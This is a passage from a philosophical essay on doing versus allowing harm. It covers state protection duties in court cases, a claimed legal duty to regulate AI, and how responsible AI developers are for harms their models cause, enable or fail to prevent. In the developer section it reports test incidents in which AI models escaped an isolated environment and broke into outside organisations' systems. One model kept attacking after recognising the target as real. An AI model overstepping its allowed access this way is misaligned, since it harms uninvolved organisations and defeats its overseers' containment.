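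This principle matters most in conflicts between a state's citizens and foreigners. A government may have special responsibilities to its own citizens, and some would use these to justify killing or torturing foreigners to protect citizens. Hosein replies that such responsibilities do not expand what the state may do to anyone else. He adds that families usually have closer ties than fellow citizens do, yet nobody may kill a stranger to save a relative. A government may sometimes harm a foreigner if the benefits are large enough, but they must be just as large when they go to its own citizens as when they go to anyone else.

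Lee is less certain, and tests the question with variations on the novel *Sophie's Choice*. A prison guard offers to free Sophie's five children, who may well die in the camp, if she shoots another prisoner, Bruno. In one version, Bruno has murdered Sophie's husband and never faced trial. Lee thinks her duty to her children might permit or even require her to shoot him. But Lee also thinks a father may not kill someone for organs to save his five children. These judgements may allow a state to be harsher towards murderers, but they give little support to harming innocent people for the sake of citizens.

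### What a state intends

The law professor Carol Steiker replied to Sunstein and Vermeule that a state kills on purpose when it executes someone, but does not intend the murders that happen when it declines to execute. Similarly, a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend may be guilty of a serious crime, but not necessarily of intentional murder.

Lee finds this insufficient, because one purposeful harm may still be better than many foreseeable ones. Suppose only twenty of Picasso's paintings survive, and a thief is about to take nineteen of them to sea in a storm. The owner of the twentieth can save the others by destroying it. Even if destroying a painting on purpose is worse than carelessly losing one, it doesn't follow that the owner should let the other nineteen go to sea. A defender of Steiker would have to add that people, unlike paintings, have rights that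 nobody may violate to save a larger number.

The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) that even if the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it matters for individuals, there is reason to doubt that it matters for states. Sunstein and Vermeule likewise point out that voters, legislators, administrators and judges all shape policy and may want different things. Hosein's case does not depend on this dispute, because an official who runs over a bystander to reach five drowning people causes the bystander's death without intending it.

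Lee's own defence of limits on punishment rests on the state's claim that it may imprison and condemn people while forbidding everyone else to take revenge. In return, the public can demand that the state punish only people whose guilt it has properly proved, and no more than they deserve. This reason applies only to states, so it would hold even if officials had no general reason to treat harm they cause as worse than harm they allow.

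### How much protection?

If Hosein is right, a state may not harm some people merely because this would save a few more. This limits what the state may do to protect people, but not how much it must pay to protect them.

Suppose a city could prevent ten killings a year by jailing fifty suspects whom it cannot convict, or by spending $30 million on patrols and street lighting. Hosein's argument counts heavily against jailing the suspects but gives no comparable reason against the patrols and lighting, which would cost a million taxpayers $30 each. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that redistributive taxes harm some people to benefit others. Hosein leaves that dispute open because many people think that the state itself creates property rights. But even if Nozick is right, paying $30 is a much smaller harm than going to jail without a conviction.

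Sunstein and Vermeule are more convincing about protecting people from domestic violence or dangerous workplaces than about executions. They point out that officials can hardly complain of lost liberty when citizens ask them to act against such dangers. This point and the division of moral labour between institutions and individuals support a state's duty to spend a great deal on safety, but they do not weaken an innocent person's claim that the state must not kill them.

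### What the courts require

Courts have had to decide how much protection people can legally demand. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case much like Hosein's example of the divorced mother. Wisconsin officials learned in 1982 that Joshua DeShaney's father might be beating him. A year later a hospital reported bruises, and a court briefly placed Joshua in the hospital's custody, but officials decided they had too little evidence to keep him from his father. A social worker visited the home nearly twenty times and recorded suspicious injuries but did not remove him. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage.

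Joshua and his mother sued under the clause of the US Constitution that forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. The majority read the clause as limiting what states may do to people, not as requiring states to protect them from one another. It recognized an exception for people whom the state holds against their will, such as prisoners, because they can't look after themselves. Joshua was in his father's custody, and the majority thought the state had neither created the danger nor made him more vulnerable to it.

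Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that Wisconsin had done more than stand by. Under its law, reports of child abuse from doctors, neighbours and police went to the county's social services department, which decided whether to act. People who might have helped Joshua could reasonably think that the department was dealing with the problem. Brennan argued that a state which "cuts off private sources of aid" and then refuses aid itself is responsible for the result. This is the most persuasive form of the argument about self-help, because the state's own arrangements may have left Joshua with less help from others.

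The majority's decision left open whether Wisconsin had a moral duty to Joshua, or even a legal duty of another kind. The state remained free to make officials liable for such failures under ordinary law. Sabasteanski (2023), in *Administrable Omissions Liability in Public Law*, argues that American courts resist claims about government inaction chiefly because they fear having no workable way to limit such claims. Courts are more willing to hear a claim when the government's actions contributed to the danger, or when a statute specifies exactly what an agency must do. These practical reasons for limiting lawsuits carry less weight when citizens ask what their government ought to do.

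European judges start from a different text, the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that the right to life be protected "by law". The European Court of Human Rights has read this as including a duty to protect people from one another. In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs.

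The test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* has two parts. The authorities must have known, or had reason to know, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people. They must also have failed to take measures within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The judges said the duty must not become an impossible or disproportionate burden, because police have limited resources, cannot predict everything people will do, and must respect suspects' rights. They found that the police had not breached the duty. English courts have also treated the test as demanding. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes a senior judge, Lord Phillips, who described the degree of risk required in *Osman* as "very high".

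The Convention requires states both to avoid killing people and to protect them from being killed, but the first duty is stricter. Police or soldiers may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from violence. When they fail to protect someone, judges ask only whether they took reasonable measures.

The court has extended the duty to dangers that threaten whole communities, even when nobody can name the future victims. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnauz in 2000. Officials had received warnings that a protective dam was damaged, but they had not repaired it or set up observation posts to alert residents. The court accepted that governments need considerable freedom in choosing how to deal with natural hazards, but it found a breach of the right to life because these officials had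 done almost nothing about a known one.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court found a breach of the right to private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not properly calculated how much greenhouse gas it could still emit. The women had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better policies would have prevented it. The judges gave states less freedom in deciding whether to set adequate targets than in choosing how to meet them.

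A year later, the International Court of Justice, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), advised the United Nations General Assembly on what states owe each other. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* reports that the court held that a risk of significant environmental harm across borders is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it, and that states must regulate private companies as well as public bodies. The duty is one of due diligence, which Verfassungsblog explains as the best efforts reasonably expected of a state in a similar situation. A state can therefore fulfil the duty even if harm occurs, and can breach it by making too little effort. Foster, at the University of Auckland, reports that the court called the standard for limiting climate change "stringent". Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes that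 the opinion is authoritative but not binding.

What lawyers describe here as a duty to prevent harm requires a state to control pollution from its own territory, so it is not much like a passer-by's duty to rescue a stranger. A state that lets its factories pollute a neighbouring country contributes to the danger, and the neighbour could complain that it would have been safer if the state had kept its emissions down. This helps explain why the duty can be so strict without making states responsible for every disaster abroad.

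### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think that there is a real chance, of uncertain size, that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not put off measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because scientists are uncertain about the risk.
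3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it is not confined to environmental dangers.
4. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
5. States therefore have a duty to regulate AI before anyone has established how likely extinction is.

To support the first step, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They concede that scientists have not agreed on the probability, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. Neither concession defeats the argument if the rest of it works, because the precautionary principle is meant for cases of uncertainty.

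The third step is easier to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the exact content of the precautionary principle. Many environmental treaties include it, but states that accepted it for chemicals or fisheries may not have agreed to follow it everywhere. A government that opposed regulation could accept that caution is wise and still deny that it has a legal obligation to other countries.

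The European decisions solidly support the fourth step, but they are hard to apply to AI. The requirement in *Osman* of an immediate risk to identified people is a poor fit for extinction, which would threaten everyone. *Budayeva* is a better precedent because it concerned a danger to the general public. Yet mudslides were a familiar hazard in Tyrnauz, and officials knew that the dam was damaged. The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* could likewise rely on decades of climate science. A court asked to order precautions against an AI catastrophe would have less evidence about how it might happen and which precautions would help.

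Borders create another difficulty. On the day of the Swiss decision, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against thirty-two other countries over their emissions, because those countries did not have jurisdiction over the claimants. Someone in Portugal who feared an AI system under development in France would face a similar obstacle, and the United States is not a party to the Convention. The International Court of Justice's opinion covers harm across borders, but it concerns environmental damage, so lawyers would need a further argument to extend it to dangerous software. They could argue that a state that lets a company endanger people abroad is in much the same position whether the danger comes from smoke or software.

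Even if governments have a duty to regulate, that duty may not settle which policy they should choose, because precaution can support opposite policies. Sunstein and Vermeule noted that opponents of the death penalty appeal to precaution when they say that a state should not execute people without clear evidence of deterrence. They suggested that supporters could also appeal to it, since a state that waits for clear evidence may be letting innocent people die. Similarly, a government that delays an AI system because it might be dangerous may also delay a medicine that the system would have helped to discover. Extinction is irreversible in a way that a late medicine usually is not, which is a good reason to give it extra weight. But the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible, so a government has to estimate both risks before it can say which policy is more cautious.

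A legal standard of reasonable effort also leaves governments a wide choice. One could require companies to report dangerous results, another could inspect their most capable models, and a third could forbid some of their work. Each might plausibly claim to have used due diligence. A government would most clearly breach the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe if it knew of the danger and did nothing, as in *Budayeva*. Legislators who want to require more can do so by statute, without first persuading a court that international law requires it.

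## Does an AI developer cause harm, enable it or only fail to prevent it?

A company that develops frontier AI can have a part in a harm in at least four ways:

- Its own model damages someone, although nobody asked it to.
- A user deliberately misuses the model.
- Many developers and users together produce a harm that none of them would have produced alone.
- A rival's model does damage that the company could have helped to stop.

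Roughly, an AI developer causes harm if its own model does the damage, and enables harm if a user misuses the model. It contributes to harm that many produce together, and only fails to prevent harm done by a rival's model. Details can change each of these answers, and the first also depends on whether a company counts as doing what its model does.

### When the model itself does the damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models were told to break into fictional targets and that they had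 no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped to run the tests.

Neither developer wanted these break-ins. The Record, a computer security news site, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The lack of intent matters for blame, but it does not settle whether the developers broke into these systems or only failed to contain models that did.

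Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, asks a similar question about driverless cars. She begins with a case of Quinn's. A man on a train to rescue five people sees someone on the track. He could pull the cord to stop the train, but he does not, because he would then be too late to save the five. Quinn thinks the man does harm through the train, because he controls it and intends it to keep going.

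Woollard agrees that people can do harm through objects, but denies that control and intention determine when they do. If someone could use a stone to stop a log from rolling into an enemy, but doesn't because they want the enemy hurt, they have both control and intention but only allow the harm. If a car skids into a pedestrian because its driver is too frightened to swerve, the driver does harm without intending to. Woollard attributes this to people treating a car as an extension of its driver's body, so that the driver counts as doing what the car does.

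Nobody has quite this relation to a driverless car. Some philosophers think such machines are more like earthquakes than people, because a machine without consciousness cannot act for reasons. Christian List thinks machines could become morally responsible agents, much as companies can. Woollard suspects that existing ideas about action may not settle who, if anyone, counts as doing what a driverless car does, and that people may have to agree on a convention. She argues that this convention would really determine who is doing harm, as the one for ordinary cars already does.

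Some conventions would still be unacceptable. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, with a pedestrian trapped in its path. The car must stop, as a human driver would have to, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian whoever or whatever is driving. Kamm thinks a machine can violate a victim's moral status for the same reason. So a convention under which nobody does harm when a machine runs someone over would leave out half of the doctrine's purpose.

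A proposal by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, which Woollard discusses, seems the most useful for judging AI developers. If people can adjust a machine and switch it off, Nyholm regards it as working under their supervision and holds them responsible for what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their models' tasks and decided when the tests ran. No danger was under way before the tests began, so the developers' role was different from failing to stop a cart that someone else had pushed. On this view, the developers did harm through carelessness, like the driver in the skidding car.

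A critic could reply that if the model is independent enough, the company only enabled the harm by removing a barrier. A company with nobody watching its test would then be less like a driver than like someone whose dog gets out through a broken fence. But these models were carrying out an instruction to break into computers. If an owner had trained a dog to attack and was exercising it on a dummy when it got out, they could hardly claim that the broken fence was their only contribution.

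Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests, not in the models' aims. The evidence for this is mixed, because one older model continued its attack even after it had identified the target as real in its written reasoning, whereas the newest of the three stopped. Where the main fault lay affects which repairs the company should make, but in either case the company's own test produced the break-ins. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although its testing partner had also missed the open connection.

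Legal duties may depend instead on whether an incident happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, but that the EU's AI Act exempts research and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that happened during tests. But an organisation whose systems a model has entered is no better off because the model was still being tested.

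The classification would change if thieves had stolen a model and used it for the attack, because the developer would then have enabled the harm through weak security. It does not change merely because a user started the model. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Nobody chose the theft, so this is not misuse, but the user may still share responsibility for leaving a powerful tool unattended. Antti Kauppinen similarly argues that people who use driverless cars create a risk, so the cars should put their users in danger before bystanders.

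### When a user misuses it

If someone uses a model to attack people, the attacker does the harm and the developer has supplied the means. Barry and Øverland count supplying the means as enabling harm. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry uses the example of a rich country that arms a dictatorship, and calls knowingly supplying the means "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm".

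An attacker's free choice does not always relieve the developer of responsibility. It matters whether the developer had reason to expect the attack. If a traveller accidentally trips a stranger at an airport, and she misses her flight and is murdered while waiting for a later one, the traveller is not responsible for the murder because he had no reason to expect it. But a country that sells weapons to a dictator, knowing what he will do with them, is still responsible even though the dictator chooses freely. Responsibility is also not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves, so someone who hires an assassin does not become half as responsible just because the assassin could have refused.

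So a user's free choice makes the user responsible, but it doesn't necessarily make the developer less responsible. The comparison with arms sales is weaker on knowledge, because a country that sells arms knows who its customer is, whereas a developer knows only that some of its many users will probably misuse the model. A shop that sells kitchen knives also knows that some customers will probably misuse them, and few people think its duty to prevent harm is as strong as an arms dealer's.

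Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to attack somebody. If 98 of those 100 attackers could have done just as much damage with a search engine, the model has made two attacks possible. A filter would stop both, but it would also turn away 10,000 harmless requests. The developer should clearly install the filter if the attacks would shut down hospitals, but this is less clear if they would deface a hobbyist's website. By contrast, the shop's knives seldom enable a crime the buyer couldn't otherwise commit, and the shop has no filter to install.

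American law relies on a similar idea. Misuse by a third party can free a manufacturer from liability as an "intervening cause", but courts now tend to allow this only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen the misuse. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, many AI companies publicly acknowledge that people may misuse their models, so they would struggle to call that misuse unforeseeable. Some courts may still reject claims against these companies. Courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard for the courts to manage. A manufacturer protected for these reasons may still have contributed to the harm.

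How much a developer owes depends on what it knew and could have done. A developer that learns a particular customer is planning an attack, and keeps serving that customer, is much like the arms seller. One that designs a model for criminals is an accomplice. If an attacker gets around good safeguards by a method nobody had thought of, the developer has still supplied the means, but it may already have done all that its duty required.

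### When many contribute a little

Some harms have no single attacker or model behind them. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention damage to the "information environment", meaning the news and other information the public relies on. Ten developers might each run a service that produces a moderate number of fake news reports, none of which does noticeable damage.

In an invented case, ten developers each run a service that produces 10 million fake reports a month, and 50 million are enough to drown out the genuine ones. If one developer shut down its service, 90 million of the 100 million fake reports would remain, and readers would be no better off. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it made no difference.

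Holly Lawford-Smith argues that individuals are not ordinarily responsible for such harms, because each person's action is rarely necessary for the result. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry responds with an example in which ten people push a boulder off a hill and crush those below, although any five of them could have moved it. If Lawford-Smith's test were correct, none of the ten would be responsible for the deaths, and adding five unnecessary pushers would have excused everyone. Barry concludes that people contribute to a harm if they belong to the group that actually causes it.

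The ten developers therefore have a duty not to harm, not merely a duty to help. If Barry is right about the people who poisoned a river together, this duty is less strict for each developer than it would be if its service were necessary for the harm. A developer's duty can become stricter even if it does nothing new. Once five of the ten services have closed, the remaining five produce exactly 50 million reports, and any one of them can end the harm by closing. Each developer then has as strong a duty to close as if it were acting alone.

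Until then, a developer that withdraws alone achieves little, so part of each developer's duty is to help bring about a rule that binds all ten. Kahn argues for this kind of duty when people produce a harm together. A developer that lobbies against such a rule makes matters worse. Barry holds that people who support harmful trade policies contribute to the resulting poverty, even if they never coordinate, because governments would have chosen differently without their support. The same reasoning would apply to companies that jointly prevent a limit on fake reports.

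### When the model belongs to a rival

If a competitor's model does damage, and a developer neither helped build that model nor supplied anything to the people who used it, the developer at most fails to prevent harm. The developer may still have done wrong. Bennett remarked that only someone who was confused would think "I could have prevented it, but I did not" was much like having had nothing to do with the matter.

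Developers can sometimes help each other prevent harm with little effort. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the disclosure helped uncover harm from another company's models. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic in turn urged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that discovers a weakness likely to affect its rivals' tests ought to tell them, even if it has no duty to spend years repairing their products.

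How much a developer must do for strangers also depends on whose freedom such a duty would restrict. Geoff Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An empty driverless car could stop the skid by driving into the motorcyclist, who would die, or it could brake and let the pedestrians die. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, but argues that if it is, requiring the car to do it would not be too demanding. The freedom to allow harm protects people's authority over their own bodies, and the car's body does not belong to it in that way. Its programmers have to decide how it should react anyway, so requiring them to make it intervene need not add to their work.

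Suppose an AI model is checking a company's software and finds signs of an ongoing attack on a hospital. A human employee who didn't raise the alarm could plead exhaustion or fear of reprisals. A model without experiences has no private life that could justify such an excuse. Its developer can object only that reporting would be technically difficult, cause too many false alarms or create legal risks for people.

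The answer is different if intervening endangers someone who depends on the machine. A driverless car that puts itself in the way of a crash also endangers its passengers. Woollard thinks the passengers' protection then becomes one against what others do to them, since they no longer decide whether to make a sacrifice. A model that revealed its user's medical records to protect a stranger would raise the same problem. The developer would be using what belongs to one person to rescue another, which is much harder to justify than sending an alarm.

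A developer is also more than a bystander if the rival's model is partly the developer's own work. This could happen if the rival copied a model that the developer had failed to secure. It could also happen less directly, through competition. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's careless practices can weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. If a developer skips its tests to release a model sooner, and this leads a competitor to do the same, the developer has some part in what the competitor's model does, though a small one, since the competitor could have run its tests anyway.

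### "If we do not build it, others will"

A developer may admit that its model is dangerous and still defend building it by pointing to its competitors. The defence runs as follows:

1. If this developer stopped, a rival would build an equally dangerous model.
2. The same people would then suffer the same harm.
3. So the developer is not responsible for the harm that its own model does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case of Howard-Snyder's that fits the first two steps. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. Yet Franz clearly killed the victim. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's presence "in no way diminishes" Franz's wrongdoing.

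Her example of an assassin with a backup leads to the same conclusion. Bennett suggested that the assassin, Sassan, at least made the victim die slightly earlier than if the backup, Baxter, had fired instead. Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that Baxter's bullet would have killed the victim at exactly the same moment. Sassan now makes no difference even to the time of death, but he has still shot someone. The third step of the defence therefore doesn't follow from the other two.

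The first two steps may still matter for deciding what to do. If a replacement is certain and exact, a developer that stops alone saves nobody, and people who want to reduce the danger should look for something more effective. But replacements are rarely so exact. If a rival would need eight more months, and the model would lead to two serious attacks a month, stopping would prevent sixteen attacks and give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. Each additional competitor may also hurry the others, in which case the developer is helping to bring about the rival models it predicts.

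It is less clear whether a developer owes less because it is replaceable. Franz's victim can't complain that they would have been safe if Franz had stayed away, and Barry asks somewhat less of the river polluters for the same reason. Howard-Snyder makes no such allowance for Franz, but Franz sets out to torture, whereas the polluters only get rid of their waste. Barry's allowance is therefore more plausible for a developer that does not want the harm, though the developer would still owe more than a bystander.

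A developer might instead argue that others would build the model less carefully. Franz's case does not refute this defence, because the developer claims to make things better. Suppose Hans would have tortured the victim for twice as long. If Franz could only torture the victim himself or leave the torture to Hans, the victim might have reason to prefer Franz. Harming someone who would otherwise suffer more is easier to justify than running over the man on the road, who was otherwise safe. But a careful developer's model may hurt people whom a rival's model would not have hurt. Those people are in the same position as the man on the road, and the developer cannot justify the harm to them by saying that others gained.

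A developer that defends itself by claiming to be more careful than its rivals must actually spend more on care, and it loses the defence if its tests are no better than theirs. Sassan knew about Baxter and could have turned his gun on him instead. Developers can't do that to their competitors, but they can support laws that would restrain every developer. One that opposes such laws while blaming its competitors helps keep them free to cause the harm if it doesn't.

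Barry uses the term "secondary responsibility" for what people ought to do once they have ruled out doing what they really ought to do. People who are going to fight an unjust war, for example, ought at least to avoid killing civilians, though this does not make the war just. Similarly, a developer that is going to build a model it should not build still ought to test it thoroughly. Outsiders can press for those tests without conceding that the developer was right to build the model.

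### Where safety work belongs

Developers use the word "safety" for work that fulfils quite different duties.

| What the developer does | Which duty is at stake | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests its own model | Duty not to harm | The danger would come from the developer's own product |
| Monitors the model after release | Duty to stop a danger it has already created | The model is in use because the developer released it |
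| Releases the model openly | Duty not to enable harm | The developer gives up the power to stop misuse |
| Researches protection against other companies' models | Duty to prevent harm | The danger comes from someone else |

Testing an AI model is like checking a car's brakes before a journey. Pedestrians don't owe the driver thanks for the check, and a driver who skips it can't excuse that by donating to a hospital. A test can also do harm itself. Anthropic had a good reason to run its tests, which was to learn what its models could do before releasing them, but the three organisations had no part in that decision. Anthropic now thinks test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

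After a release, the developer has already created the danger, though usually without fault. Its duty to monitor therefore resembles the poisoner's duty to warn the drinker, and falls between the duty not to harm and the duty to rescue strangers. Monitoring can make a difference. Anthropic believes that watching its test logs as they came in would have revealed the open connection sooner. It also says that the safeguards on its public models, which it had left off for the tests, would have blocked the break-ins.

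An open release means publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter the model. The developer can no longer remove a user or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. If people count as doing what a machine does only while they supervise it, a developer that gives up control would move from causing harm to enabling it. Oddly, it would then be required to do less to prevent harm just as the danger became harder to stop. Similarly, Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable, meaning liable even without carelessness, for dangerous objects that have left their control.

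We can avoid this result by judging the release itself. Someone who throws away the only key to a cage can't later use their inability to lock it as an excuse. The developer still has every option open when it decides to release the model, so it must take any precautions then that it won't be able to take afterwards. A weak model may need only slight precautions, and open release also lets outsiders find and repair faults. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, the developer would need good evidence that it adds little to what attackers already have.

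Research on protecting people from other companies' models is prevention in the ordinary sense, and a developer may limit what it spends on it. The developer can't use such research to make up for neglecting its own model. Suppose $10 million would pay either for tests that prevent four break-ins by the developer's model or for research that prevents five equally serious break-ins by rivals' models. The research would prevent one more break-in, but the four potential victims of the developer's own model have a complaint against the developer that the other five do not, just as someone who drinks poison has a complaint against the poisoner. If this complaint carries extra weight, the developer should fund the tests first.

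## Is it wrong to expose people to a risk if nobody is hurt in the end?

Suppose a developer skips its safety tests and releases its model, and nobody is hurt. Many people would still say the developer took a chance it had no right to take. Whether they are right matters because most safety duties apply before anyone knows whether harm will follow. If skipping a test were wrong only when somebody got hurt, developers could not tell in time whether they had to run it.

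Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) gives the example of someone who drives recklessly but hits nobody. This driver may have wronged people without harming them.

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, raised the same question on a larger scale. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them studied the problem. They thought ignition very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. We now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who went ahead with the test did not know this. Whether they acted wrongly depends on the evidence they had then, not on how the test turned out.

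### Expected harm

The simplest view is that risk matters only because it may lead to harm. A choice is then as bad as its expected harm, the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing one person counts as 0.01 deaths, whether or not anyone dies.

People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it can adapt this view. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. It ranks possible outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favour each, so killing someone ranks below failing to save someone. It then weights each outcome by its probability.

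Suppose a driver is taking a passenger to hospital, and speeding would lower the passenger's chance of dying by 10 percentage points but carry a 2% chance of killing a pedestrian. Suppose also that causing a death counts ten times as much as failing to prevent one. The risk to the pedestrian then counts for 0.2 (ten times 2%) and the benefit to the passenger for 0.1, so the driver must not speed. If the chance of killing a pedestrian were 0.5%, the risk would count for 0.05, and the driver would be allowed to speed.

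Expected harm explains why a reckless driver chose badly, but not how the driver might have wronged the pedestrians who got home safely. Someone might load one of a revolver's six chambers, point the gun at a sleeping stranger and pull the trigger. If the gun only clicks and the stranger never finds out, the shooter still seems to have wronged that stranger in particular, as well as chosen badly.

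The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk without justification wrongs people in itself, because it takes safe options away from them. If someone lays traps around a neighbour's house, the neighbour has fewer safe ways to leave, even if they never step on a trap. This explanation fits the neighbour better than the sleeper, because the sleeper wasn't planning to go anywhere. It also leaves open which risks are justified.

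### Justifying a risk to each person

Some risks must be permissible, since even using a gas cooker carries a tiny risk of an explosion. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, draws on Woollard's idea that people's bodies and belongings are theirs to use. If people could cook, drive or play sport only when they were certain of harming no one, they would have little control over their own lives. Unruh therefore thinks people may impose a risk if it is small enough and a ban on imposing it would restrict them significantly. Someone who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony onto the pavement can't use this defence, because a ban would restrict them very little.

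The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson judges whole practices instead of single acts. He thinks it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Motorists endanger one another, but they all gain from being able to drive. A factory that endangers only its neighbours, and sends its profits elsewhere, fails Hansson's test. Driving may also fail it for someone who lives beside a busy road and never travels.

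The philosopher Johann Frick asks what each person could expect at the moment of choice. Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 of a country's million people. A vaccine would prevent all these deaths but would kill ten people, whom nobody can identify in advance. The vaccine lowers each person's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so everybody has reason to accept it.

One objection is that some people are certain to be harmed. The government knows that about ten people will die from the vaccine, and their good odds beforehand don't undo their deaths. But without the vaccine, the odds would be worse and a thousand people would die. Almost any large programme, including a road network, is certain to kill somebody, so that certainty can't be enough to rule a programme out.

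MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a harder case from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed not to brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of two or more patients on board. Suppose the town has 100,000 residents, all equally likely to be patients or pedestrians, and the ambulance would save five people a year and run over one. Buying it would lower everyone's yearly chance of dying by 4 in 100,000. Yet buying it seems wrong, just as it is wrong for Foot's driver to run over the man on the road.

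MacAskill and Mogensen think buying the ambulance would be wrong even if the town wanted it merely because it is efficient, in a world where the law requires every vehicle to drive itself. They are replying to the objection that the purchase may seem wrong only because the town wants a machine to do what a human driver is not allowed to do.

The vaccine and the ambulance both improve everyone's prospects, so prospects can't be all that matters. One difference is that no nurse gives the vaccine to someone they know it will kill, whereas the ambulance keeps going when a particular pedestrian is in front of it. A supporter of Frick's view could require every later step of a plan to be justifiable to each person when it is taken, a test the vaccine would pass but the ambulance would fail.

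### A drive to the supermarket

If people must avoid even a chance of causing harm, they may have to avoid doing almost anything. MacAskill and Mogensen argue for this conclusion roughly as follows:

1. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, and some of them will conceive a child at a slightly different moment.
2. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person comes to exist.
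3. That person will affect many others, and over the generations the drive will cause many deaths and prevent many others.
4. The driver has no reason to expect it to prevent more deaths than it causes.
5. Causing a death counts for more than preventing one.
6. So the driver should stay at home, and people should generally do as little as possible.

The third step assumes only ordinary behaviour. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in a thousand accidents are fatal. At these rates, about one in a hundred motorists who exist because of the drive will be in a fatal accident.

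The argument for the fifth step uses an imaginary pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, and the total determines whether the roll saves a life or kills someone. Most people who accept a strict duty not to harm would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing.

Staying at home also leads to deaths, but the driver seems merely to allow these. Suppose that either choice leads to ten deaths and ten rescues in the distant future, that a death counts 3 points against someone who causes it and 1 point against someone who allows it, and that each rescue counts 1 point in favour. Driving then scores minus 20 and staying at home scores zero. Rescues count the same in both cases because people have no special reason to be the rescuer. For example, someone who could save one patient with a vial of medicine should leave it for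 a colleague who could save five with it.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that people should sit still as absurd, and they use it to challenge the belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. They think the most promising way to avoid the conclusion is for people to devote their lives to improving the distant future, for instance by making human extinction less likely. The expected benefits could then outweigh the harms, but this would demand far more than most defenders of that belief think morality requires.

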